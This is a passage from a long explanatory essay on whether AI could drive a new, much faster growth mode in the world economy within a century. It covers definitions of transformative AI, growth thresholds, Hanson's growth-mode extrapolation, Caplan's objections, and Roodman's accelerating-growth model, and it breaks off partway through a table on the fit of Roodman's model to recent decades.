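# Whether AI will start a new growth mode within a century, and what forecasts look like if it does not

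## What a growth mode is and when AI counts as transformative

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's output, adjusted for inflation. The usual measure of world output is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year, which equals population multiplied by average income. GWP has grown by roughly 3 percent a year since 1900, but for most of history growth was far slower. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites estimates that growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Tom Davidson wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

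A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate, much faster than in the period before it. On this view, farming began one mode and industry began another. The data on ancient economies are uncertain enough that growth may instead have risen fairly smoothly over thousands of years. Davidson gives some weight to both views.

One explanation for the past changes is that a different input to production became scarce. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Anton Korinek argues that land limited output in the farming age because it could feed only so many people. After industrialisation, people could build as many machines as they wanted, so labour became the scarce input. Wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since. Labour would no longer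 limit output if AI and robots could do all human work. Economists and forecasters disagree about whether that will happen within a century or so, and about how much faster the economy would grow if it did.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the annual rate becomes a large difference in the size of the economy over decades. Under the rule of 70, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, the number of years the economy takes to double in size. The rule is slightly off at high rates. At 30 percent growth it gives 2.3 years, while the exact figure with annual compounding is 2.6.

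| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (start = 1) | Size after 30 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 51 | about 2,600 |

Thirty years of growth at 30 percent a year would equal more than 260 years at the present 3 percent. The 15 percent row matters because a 2026 bet on AI and growth uses that rate as its threshold.

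GWP and living standards can grow at different rates. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. GWP has grown faster because population was rising and poorer countries were catching up. If world population shrinks, GWP will grow more slowly than average income, and any GWP threshold will be harder to reach.

### Karnofsky's definition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He gave this definition when the organisation was deciding how much of its money to direct to AI, and most later definitions start from it.

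Transformative AI is defined by its effect, while older terms such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are defined by abilities. Karnofsky wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so it hardly mattered whether a machine resembled a human mind. A system could lack most human skills and still qualify. Karnofsky's example is AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. AI could also match people on every test of ability and not be transformative, if it left the world much as it was.

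The short definition leaves a great deal to judgement, as Karnofsky admits, so the same post adds a more detailed one with three alternative criteria. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- AI systems "capable of fulfilling all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided by humans", when they create some further technology that "ultimately becomes widely credited with being the most significant driver" of a transition on that scale.
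- AI systems that can perform, unaided, the "tasks that currently (in 2016) account for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide", or those that earn "over 50% of total world wages", at "costs in the same range as what it would cost to employ humans".
- "Surveillance, autonomous weapons, or other AI-centric technology" so advanced that it is itself the main driver of such a transition.

The criterion about jobs and wages covers only what AI can do and at what price, so AI could meet it without changing the economy. The criterion about scientists also requires that the resulting technology transform the world. Karnofsky says that neither definition "strictly implies the other", but he expects that anything that met the detailed version would quite likely meet the short one. Much of the later dispute is about whether AI that can do half the world's paid work as cheaply as people would make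 the economy grow several times faster.

Under the surveillance and weapons criterion, AI could count as transformative by changing who holds power enough to remake civilisation, even if growth were no faster than before. A new growth mode, the economic form that such a transition might take, is therefore a narrower idea than transformative AI.

Readers often take Karnofsky's definition to describe a smaller change than he meant. A later note from Open Philanthropy reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. The note charts six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential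 of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) similarly argues that electricity and the internal combustion engine transformed daily life, but that neither on its own changed the nature of civilisation as farming did. AI could have effects as wide as those of electricity and still fall short of the 2016 definition.

Other writers define transformative AI differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it by ability, as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define it by mechanism, as AI that lets machines replace labour closely enough to drive growth on their own. A date or probability for transformative AI therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the forecaster used.

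### Output, technology and ideas

To put numbers on "much faster growth", economists start from a production function, a formula that gives output from the inputs that go into it. A standard version is

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, software) and *L* is labour. *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about one third. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If capital alone doubles, output rises by only about 26 percent, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines.

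The formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers, at 1. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output more severely. Trammell and Korinek put today's value for capital and labour at no more than 1.

Nobody observes *A* directly, so statisticians take output growth, subtract the part that growth in hours worked and capital can explain, and treat the remainder as growth in TFP. RAND, an American research organisation, calls that remainder the best available proxy for technology.

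In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output, because people invest part of what they produce. Output per worker then grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by (1 − α), or about one and a half times as fast as TFP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes 1.25 percent a year as the normal rate of TFP growth. That corresponds to growth in output per worker of 1.9 percent a year, close to the historical US rate.

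Where does growth in *A* come from? The economist Charles Jones gives the most widely used answer. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, treats *A* as the stock of ideas and uses this idea-production equation:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, and *R* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as the stock of ideas grows.

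The main result takes two steps. For growth to be steady, the left side has to stay constant, so the right side must too. That happens only if the rise in *R* exactly offsets the drag from a larger *A*, which gives

growth rate of ideas = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of researchers.

Income per person rises with the stock of ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea at once (Jones's example is the code for a spreadsheet program, which somebody has to write only once). Steady growth in living standards therefore requires the number of researchers to keep growing, and a large but constant number is not enough. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so long-run growth in this model depends on population growth.

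*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, so research effort that grows by 4 percent a year yields TFP growth of 1.25 percent. If research effort jumps tenfold once and then grows at 4 percent as before, the stock of ideas ends up about twice as large as it would have been, and its growth rate gradually falls back to 1.25 percent. Economists call this a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output after which growth returns to its earlier rate.

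The case for a positive β is strong. If β were zero, growth would have sped up as research expanded. Jones reports that American TFP growth has instead stayed flat or declined since the 1930s, while research effort rose many times over. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip came to require 18 times the research effort it took in the early 1970s.

Economic growth is less closely tied to population growth over decades than over centuries. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to longer schooling, a better match of people to jobs and a rising share of people in research. None of these can increase indefinitely, so growth could slow a good deal even before population growth does. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) still treats population growth as the fundamental driver, but the allocation of research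 determines how strongly it affects productivity. AI matters so much in this framework because machines that did research would add to *R*, and their number need not follow the human population.

### Numerical thresholds

Davidson asks whether GWP will grow by more than 30 percent a year by 2100, and calls this explosive growth. That is about ten times the present rate, which fits Karnofsky's comparison fairly well, since the step from 0.3 to 3 percent was also tenfold. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra set a slightly lower threshold in a draft report on AI timelines, counting AI as transformative if it drives GWP growth to around 20 to 30 percent a year.

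The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal moved to a lower standard. Their 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mentions 30 percent output growth as one of several possible markers and warns against expecting a sharp boundary on any of them. The 2025 version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical averages, according to a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

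If average TFP growth is 1.25 percent a year, the threshold is 3.75 to 6.25 percent a year. The production function above implies that output per worker would then grow by roughly 6 to 9 percent a year. Under the idea-production equation, research effort would have to grow by 12 to 20 percent a year to sustain that TFP growth, compared with 4 percent now.

Whether AI counts as transformative depends heavily on which years go into the average growth rate it is compared with. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2024), American TFP grew by about 0.6 percent a year in the period before the mid-1990s, by 1.5 percent in the following decade and by only 0.4 percent after 2005. If the average covered only the years after 2005, growth during the internet boom would be almost four times the average and the boom would count as transformative. The definition cannot be meant to include that, so a long baseline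 makes more sense.

The table applies the standards to three growth rates, assuming a constant workforce and the 1.25 percent baseline. The last row refers to the economist Robin Hanson's extrapolation from earlier growth modes, in which the world economy doubles within weeks.

| Standard | 5 percent | 10 percent | 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth at 3 times its average (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | narrowly fails | passes | usually passes |
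| GWP growth of 20 percent (low end of Cotra's range) | fails | fails | passes |
| GWP growth above 30 percent (Davidson) | fails | fails | passes |
| A jump as large as Hanson's pattern implies | fails | fails | fails |

The "usually" is there because output can grow when TFP does not. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines could replace workers entirely, the economy could expand rapidly just by building more machines, without improving them. Growth of 40 percent a year from that source would easily pass Davidson's test but fail the one based on TFP. Hanson's pattern requires much faster growth than any of the others. An economy growing at 40 percent a year still takes about two years to double.

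Growth of 5 percent a year is hard to classify. Over a century it would multiply world output about 130 times, compared with 19 times at 3 percent, and people living through it would hardly call it ordinary. But it is less than double the present rate, and the industrial revolution multiplied the growth rate by much more.

### Ways to reach a no-new-mode outcome

A no-new-mode outcome is a century in which AI, however capable, does not move the economy to a much faster rate of growth that lasts. Quite different histories would lead to this outcome, and evidence against one of them may have little bearing on the others.

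- AI able to replace most labour does not arrive in time. For explosive growth, according to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, AI would have to take over most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories, and early enough for growth to build up. A deadline can also mislead. Open Philanthropy's note suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of them were still to come.

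- Such AI arrives, and growth stays ordinary. Davidson treats this as a separate question, and puts the chance of explosive growth, once human-level AI exists, at more than one in three. One reason for doubt comes from work by the economist Benjamin Jones that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describe: even with unlimited machine intelligence, innovation would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

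- AI gives only a level effect. Suppose that it doubles world output once, over ten years, on top of 3 percent trend growth. GWP would grow by about 10 percent a year for that decade and then go back to 3 percent. Halfway through, nobody could tell this from a new growth mode by looking at the growth rate alone.

- Growth rises but stays below the threshold. In a paper for EIG (2026), an American think tank, the economist Chad Syverson considers a sustained increase in annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. After thirty years output per hour would be some 23 percent higher than without it, a large gain that comes nowhere near any of the thresholds. The modest scenario in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, has AI adding less than half a percentage point to GDP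 growth by 2030.

- The statistics miss the change. Agrawal and colleagues also describe work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how GDP overlooks free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services. Life could then change at great speed while recorded growth stayed near 3 percent, and a forecaster who had bet on the recorded figure would lose.

- Catastrophe or deliberate restraint prevents it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points to a model by Charles Jones that weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction, and to one by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. A catastrophe on that scale would still satisfy Karnofsky's short definition, since it would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

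## Robin Hanson's three growth modes and his extrapolation to a fourth

The idea of a world economy that doubles within weeks comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to two million years of world output and worked out what would follow if the next change resembled the earlier ones. He revised the paper until the end of 2000. The fitted numbers and forecast dates used here come from the May 2000 web text. He words the forecast more cautiously in the December 2000 PDF, but the growth he describes is no slower.

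### Fitting two million years of output

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. He reasoned that most people in history lived near subsistence, so output was roughly proportional to population. In De Long's series, Hanson replaced three old population guesses for the time before 10,000 BC with two newer ones that draw on genetic evidence: about ten thousand people around two million BC, and half a million around 750,000 BC. The revised series had 54 data points.

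Hanson's simpler model is a sum of exponentials, which are curves with a constant doubling time. If a slow curve starts much larger than a fast one, their total follows the slow curve for a long time and then the fast one. The best fit with four curves has doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years and an average error of 1.8 percent. Hanson also tried a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises with its size, but it missed the data by 10 percent and reached infinite output in 2004.

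The 58-year curve is hard to interpret. It is the largest of the four only between 1730 and 1903, and it seems to be there because the passage from farming to industry was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Hanson's preferred model therefore drops it and lets the data settle how gradual each passage was. Two curves *x* and *y* combine as

$$C = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, and as *a* approaches zero the switch becomes endlessly slow. Hanson reads a value above 1 as a new way of producing that displaces the old one, and a value below 1 as two ways that help each other along.

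| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part | Doublings of output | Exponent *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The first row gives the growth in the size of the largest animal brains, not economic output. Hanson includes it as a reference because an economy of human-like creatures could not exist until brains reached human size.

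The preferred model misses the data by 1.7 percent on average. Both models have eight adjustable parameters, and the total squared error of the CES version is only 8.5 percent smaller. The choice between three and four modes matters a good deal for the forecast, but the data hardly favour either, and the case for three is mostly that they are easier to interpret.

### Why the industrial doubling time is 6.3 years and not 15

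World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In March 2000 a reader, Hal Finney, questioned the 6.3-year doubling time on a mailing list. Hanson replied that the world was still in the middle of the transition, where growth runs at only half its final rate.

The half follows from the formula, in which the growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two curves' growth rates. The weight on industry is *y*<sup>a</sup> ÷ (*x*<sup>a</sup> + *y*<sup>a</sup>), which is one half in 2020, when the fitted curves are equal. A 6.3-year doubling time means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, so the economy grows by between 5 and 6 percent in the model in 2020. The same calculation gives doubling times of 16 years for 1975 and about a century for 1750, both close to the recorded figures.

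Because the exponent is so low, the transition takes more than four centuries. Industry's weight passes one tenth around 1806 and reaches nine tenths around 2234.

Growth since 2000 has not followed this path. The fitted model implies that output should double in about 13 years, with the growth rate still rising. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that output doubled between 2000 and 2019. In the online discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, one participant objects that Hanson's curve implies growth should accelerate towards 12 percent a year, while actual growth has slowed since 1960. Another defends the general picture, arguing that industry reached Britain and the Netherlands long before Japan, and that a single world curve combines those separate dates into one late transition.

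It is also doubtful that anything real doubles every 6.3 years. Running the industrial curve backwards from 2020 gives an industrial economy in 1700 smaller than a millionth of one person's subsistence income. No such sector existed, so the 6.3 years is better read as a feature of the curve's shape than as a real growth rate. Hanson did look for real quantities that might fit, noting that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of American engineers every 10. On that basis he suggests, "though only weakly", that networks of specialists sharing knowledge set the industrial mode apart.

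### From three modes to a doubling time of two weeks

Hanson estimates the next mode's doubling time by comparing each past mode with the one before it. Hunting doubled about 150 times as fast as animal brains, farming about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of these. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing it by the three speed-ups gives 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and end the year 67 million times as large.

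Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on which model he uses. The four-curve model has four speed-ups, two of them small because they lead into and out of the 58-year curve. It gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years for the next mode. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19 percent a year, below Davidson's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. The result also changes if the preferred model uses the observed doubling time of 15 years instead of the fitted 6.3. The latest speed-up is then a factor of about 60, and repeating it gives a doubling time of three months.

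Estimating the arrival date requires a separate assumption about how long a mode lasts. Hanson measures that duration in doublings, and the May 2000 text has three sets of dates.

| What stays similar from mode to mode | Dates based on human modes | Date based on animal brains |
|---|---|---|
| Total growth of output, four-curve model | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Total growth of output, CES model | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
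| Doublings of the mode's own curve after it takes over, CES model | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when Hanson published them. By 2000 output had doubled more than nine times under industry, more than under hunting or farming, so a rule that modes end after eight or nine doublings was already false. In the preferred model, the only date left from that rule is 2072, which depends entirely on animal brains. The dates in the last row are still possible because the count for them starts at 2020, when the fitted industrial curve takes over.

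The later dates have their own problem because they assume the economy will double much faster than it has lately. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), an essay for general readers, Hanson expects a new mode within about seven more doublings of the industrial economy, which he equates with seventy years. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, seven doublings take about 133 years. At 3 percent growth they take 164, which moves the deadline from the 2070s to the 2160s. Slow growth therefore postpones the forecast without refuting it, so the forecast is hard to test within anyone's lifetime. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objected that if the change came in 2130, Hanson would be right but everyone who remembered the forecast would be dead.

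Hanson's forecast has also varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), the first announcement, predicted a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 text gave a doubling time of weeks and concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century. The abstract of the December 2000 version gave a doubling time of days, but said the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode. In the later wording of the conclusion, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth* on the blog Cold Takes, the economy "could see" such a change, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". The 2004 essay narrowed this to between 7 and 16 days. Hanson has since come to forecast population decline and a pause in innovation.

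Such a transition would give little warning. Its length depends on the doubling time of the new mode. With the same exponent that gives four centuries for the industrial transition, most of the next one would take about three years. In Hanson's illustration, the economy grows by 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. Anyone who waited for the statistics to confirm the change would have a year or two to act.

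### How well the method predicts

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the century that followed. The four-curve model forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as the estimate from the full data, but it put the date when industry takes over at 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the method is less reliable on timing than on growth rates.

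This test is easier than forecasting a fourth mode, which does not appear in the data. The industrial acceleration was well under way by 1900, so the models only had to project a mode that had already begun.

A harder test is to apply the rule using only what a forecaster in the farming age could have known. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two speed-ups known by then gives a next doubling time of between 3.7 and 6 years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years, though well below the observed 15 years. The rule does badly on timing, since if farming had lasted for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, industry would have taken over around AD 3200. So if the rule has any merit, it is as a guide to how fast a new mode would grow, and it could easily miss the date by centuries.

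### Two transitions as a base rate

A base rate is how often an event has happened in the past, which a forecaster uses as a starting point before looking at the particular case. If we count by years, the base rate for new growth modes depends on an arbitrary choice of period. Farming and industry are two transitions in 10,000 years, or 2 percent per century. Over Hanson's full two million years, the same two transitions come to 0.01 percent per century.

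Counting by doublings of output gives a much higher figure. Output doubled about 26 times between two million BC and 2000 (8.9 + 7.6 + 9.2 across the three modes in the table), with two transitions, or one for every 13 doublings. At 3 percent growth the economy doubles 4.3 times in a century. If each doubling carries the same chance of a transition, the probability of at least one in the next century is about 28 percent. At 2 percent growth it is 20 percent.

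The two counts differ so much because the count by years treats all centuries alike, including the thousands in which the economy barely grew. In a typical century of the farming age, the economy grew by about a ninth of a doubling, so a century at today's pace contains as much growth as nearly forty farming centuries.

The better count depends on what causes transitions. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that people make more attempts to find one as the economy grows. In either case, the timing of transitions would depend on output rather than on the number of years elapsed. This is plausible, and the count by doublings also depends far less on where the record starts. But nobody has shown that transitions work like this, and Karnofsky says in the Cold Takes post that there is no very strong reason to expect growth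 modes to follow any pattern in timing or speed.

Two transitions in 26 doublings are too few to give a precise estimate. By the usual statistical standard, they are compatible with a chance of another transition of about 4 to 70 percent per century. The direction of change is also uncertain. A commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that three shifts in the same direction are not statistically significant, since a fair coin often lands the same way three times in a row. A reply there noted that the last three shifts were nonetheless all to faster modes.

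The prehistoric data are also weak. In the post on testing the model, Hanson describes the data for the animal, hunting and early farming periods as "pretty poor". This may affect the hunting doubling time less than one might expect. That figure rests almost entirely on the population growing from ten thousand to about four million over two million years. If the ten thousand is wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the doubling time lies anywhere between about 190,000 and 300,000 years, and the lowest forecast moves from 1.3 weeks to between 1.0 and 1.6. The bigger uncertainty is whether hunting was a steady mode at all. In the discussion of Ben Garfinkel's paper *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one contributor thinks it likely that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the variation in population before farming.

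The same doubt applies to the industrial transition. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the lengths of successive doublings of world output since the year 1, based on De Long's estimates: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The list shows no long plateau followed by a jump, so it could equally describe continuous acceleration, the rival account that Roodman models. In the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, Roodman also argues that almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, states how the errors around the curve should behave. Without that, there is no rigorous way to tell whether three exponentials fit better than the alternatives, though Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes.

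All these figures are conditional on a faster mode being possible. Hanson states that condition in his paper's abstract and allows that the economy may be near fundamental limits. Evidence from past transitions cannot establish whether a faster mode is possible, so someone who thinks there is an even chance that it is should halve the 28 percent to 14 percent.

### Inventions that did not start a mode

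Hanson argues in his 2004 essay that nearly all the inventions that changed the world belong to an existing growth mode, which is why he counts only two transitions. Writing, cities, printing, steam engines, electricity and radio helped the economy keep growing at its usual rate, but they did not permanently raise that rate. Hanson admits that nobody knows exactly what did raise it.

This keeps transitions rare, but it also lowers the odds that any particular invention will start one. If hundreds of major innovations produced two transitions, we should by default expect the next innovation, however important, to belong to the industrial mode. Anyone who claims AI is different needs a reason specific to AI. Hanson's reason is that about 70 percent of world income pays for human labour, while land and energy take only a small share of spending, so a machine that could do almost everything people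 do would affect costs more than any new energy source could. When Finney forwarded the essay to a mailing list, he asked how this view fit with Hanson's argument elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer.

### Caplan's criticism

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Hanson thanks in the paper for comments, rejects the forecast. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by software copies of human brains, called ems, in which output doubles every month or faster. Responding to the book on the economics website Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that whatever happens with AI, the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month.

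Caplan set out the argument's two parts in a longer exchange with Hanson on the same site. First, zoning rules alone might prevent such growth, and other regulations, scarce natural resources and a shortage of good locations could also limit it. Second, almost all fantastic claims turn out to be false, so Caplan starts from a probability near zero and finds nothing in the book strong enough to raise it. He would allow a 1 percent chance that ems appear within a century. If they do, he considers one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that output then doubles monthly.

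Hanson answers that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He adds that a city or nation that overcame the obstacles to much faster growth might quickly dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong motive to do it. Caplan replies that this understates the task, because the economy would face "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", with more of them the faster it grew.

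Hanson has the better argument about the prior probability of another large jump in growth. Growth has sped up enormously at least once and probably twice, so a prior of one in a million is hard to defend. Caplan's argument about bottlenecks is more convincing as an objection to the two-week doubling time Hanson projects. When industry replaced farming, the doubling time fell from about 900 years to between 15 and 20, which still left people time to plan a factory, get permission for it, build it and train the staff before the economy doubled again. If the economy doubled every two weeks, all of that would have to happen in days, and neither earlier transition is evidence that it can.

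The dispute does not address most doubling times between two weeks and 15 years. A doubling time of two years, for instance, is far slower than Hanson's forecast and consistent with Caplan's verdict, but it would still be explosive growth by Davidson's standard.

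## David Roodman's model of accelerating growth and the slowdown since the 1960s

Hanson's account puts nearly all of history's acceleration into a few jumps between steady modes. On a rival account, the growth rate rose continuously as the economy got larger. Farming and industry look like bumps on one long curve, and explosive growth this century would continue that curve. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic or superexponential growth. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy when he wrote the paper, developed the most careful statistical version of this account.

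### How growth feeds on itself

The economist Michael Kremer set out the usual explanation for accelerating growth in 1993. For most of history, better farming increased the number of people rather than their average income. More people had more ideas, and any number of people could use the same idea. A larger population therefore improved its technology faster, which increased the food supply faster and let the population grow faster too.

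In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) gives the example of an economy that uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation invests four times as much, raising each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output grew fourfold and then ninefold, although the economy invested the same share of it each time.

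A short formula captures the pattern:

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = s\,Y^{B}$$

Here *Y* is GWP, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant. If *B* is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, so output becomes infinite at a definite date. The same happens for any *B* above 0, and the time left until that date is 1 ÷ (*B* × current growth rate).

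Two forecasts of this kind have already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the formula to 2,000 years of population figures and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a similar curve to world output from the year 1 to 1973. The curve explains more than 99 percent of the variation and comes within 2 percent of actual output in 1973, but it reaches infinity in 1987, so a close fit to past data evidently doesn't guarantee that the predicted date is right.

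Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpret it as an abrupt change to a new regime. They suggest that this change had already begun when population growth peaked around 1970. The formula reaches infinity partly because it treats progress as an endless series of tiny steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows that a related model, calculated in separate steps, never reaches infinity in finite time.

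Even if output never becomes infinite, it could still become enormous. Roodman thinks two other omissions matter more. The model leaves out how people change their behaviour as conditions change, and it leaves out limits on energy and natural resources. When he adds a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy takes off and then collapses. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could depart sharply from that trend, upwards or downwards.

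### A model with chance in it

Earlier curves treated history as smooth. Roodman adds random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that an epidemic which shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. The equation is

$$dY = (sY^{1+B} + \delta Y)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\,dW$$

The first bracket contains the growth formula and a small steady loss, δ. The last term is the shock, and σ sets its size. Roodman chose this form for the shock partly because it keeps the equation solvable, and he admits that it may misstate how random history has been.

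His preferred data for gross world product (GWP) run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices. He estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, the median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of about 16 years either side. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, but this calculation assumes the equation is right and so is not evidence for it. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson restates the result as an even chance that GWP growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2043.

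The date depends a good deal on which data go in.

| Series | *B* | Median date of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
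| Population from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

Roodman prefers figures by decade because the booms and slumps in yearly data, which cancel out over time, can hide growth's long-run tendency to accelerate. The reason is sound, but the choice makes the predicted explosion 26 years earlier.

Roodman reposted the paper in May 2026 with the same June 2020 date on the title page, data that still end in 2019 and the same preferred estimate of 2047. The clearest change is in the abstract. In the 2020 abstract, Roodman presented the first internally consistent statistical model of world economic history and noted that it fits the 19th-century surge and the steady growth of recent decades poorly. The new abstract omits the poor fit, which the paper still acknowledges, and presents the model as an "outside view", a forecast from broad historical patterns, to set against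 the "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. The new version adds no data, so it does not test the forecast against the years after 2019.

### How badly recent decades fit

Roodman checks the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date, simulating thousands of paths forward, and seeing where actual output falls among them. Output was at about the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. All four observations since 1990 are at low percentiles. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would occur in random order, but a test rejects this (*p* = 0.007).

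The model's error is easier to see in growth rates. The table compares actual growth, calculated from Roodman's data, with the rate his preferred equation implies, given the size of the economy at the start of each decade.

| Decade | Actual growth per year | Growth from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 5.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 1970s | 3.8 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 1980s | 3.1 percent | 3.5 percent |
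| 1990s | 3.1 percent | 4.2 percent |
| 2000s | 3.8 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 2010s | 3.6 percent | 6.2 percent |

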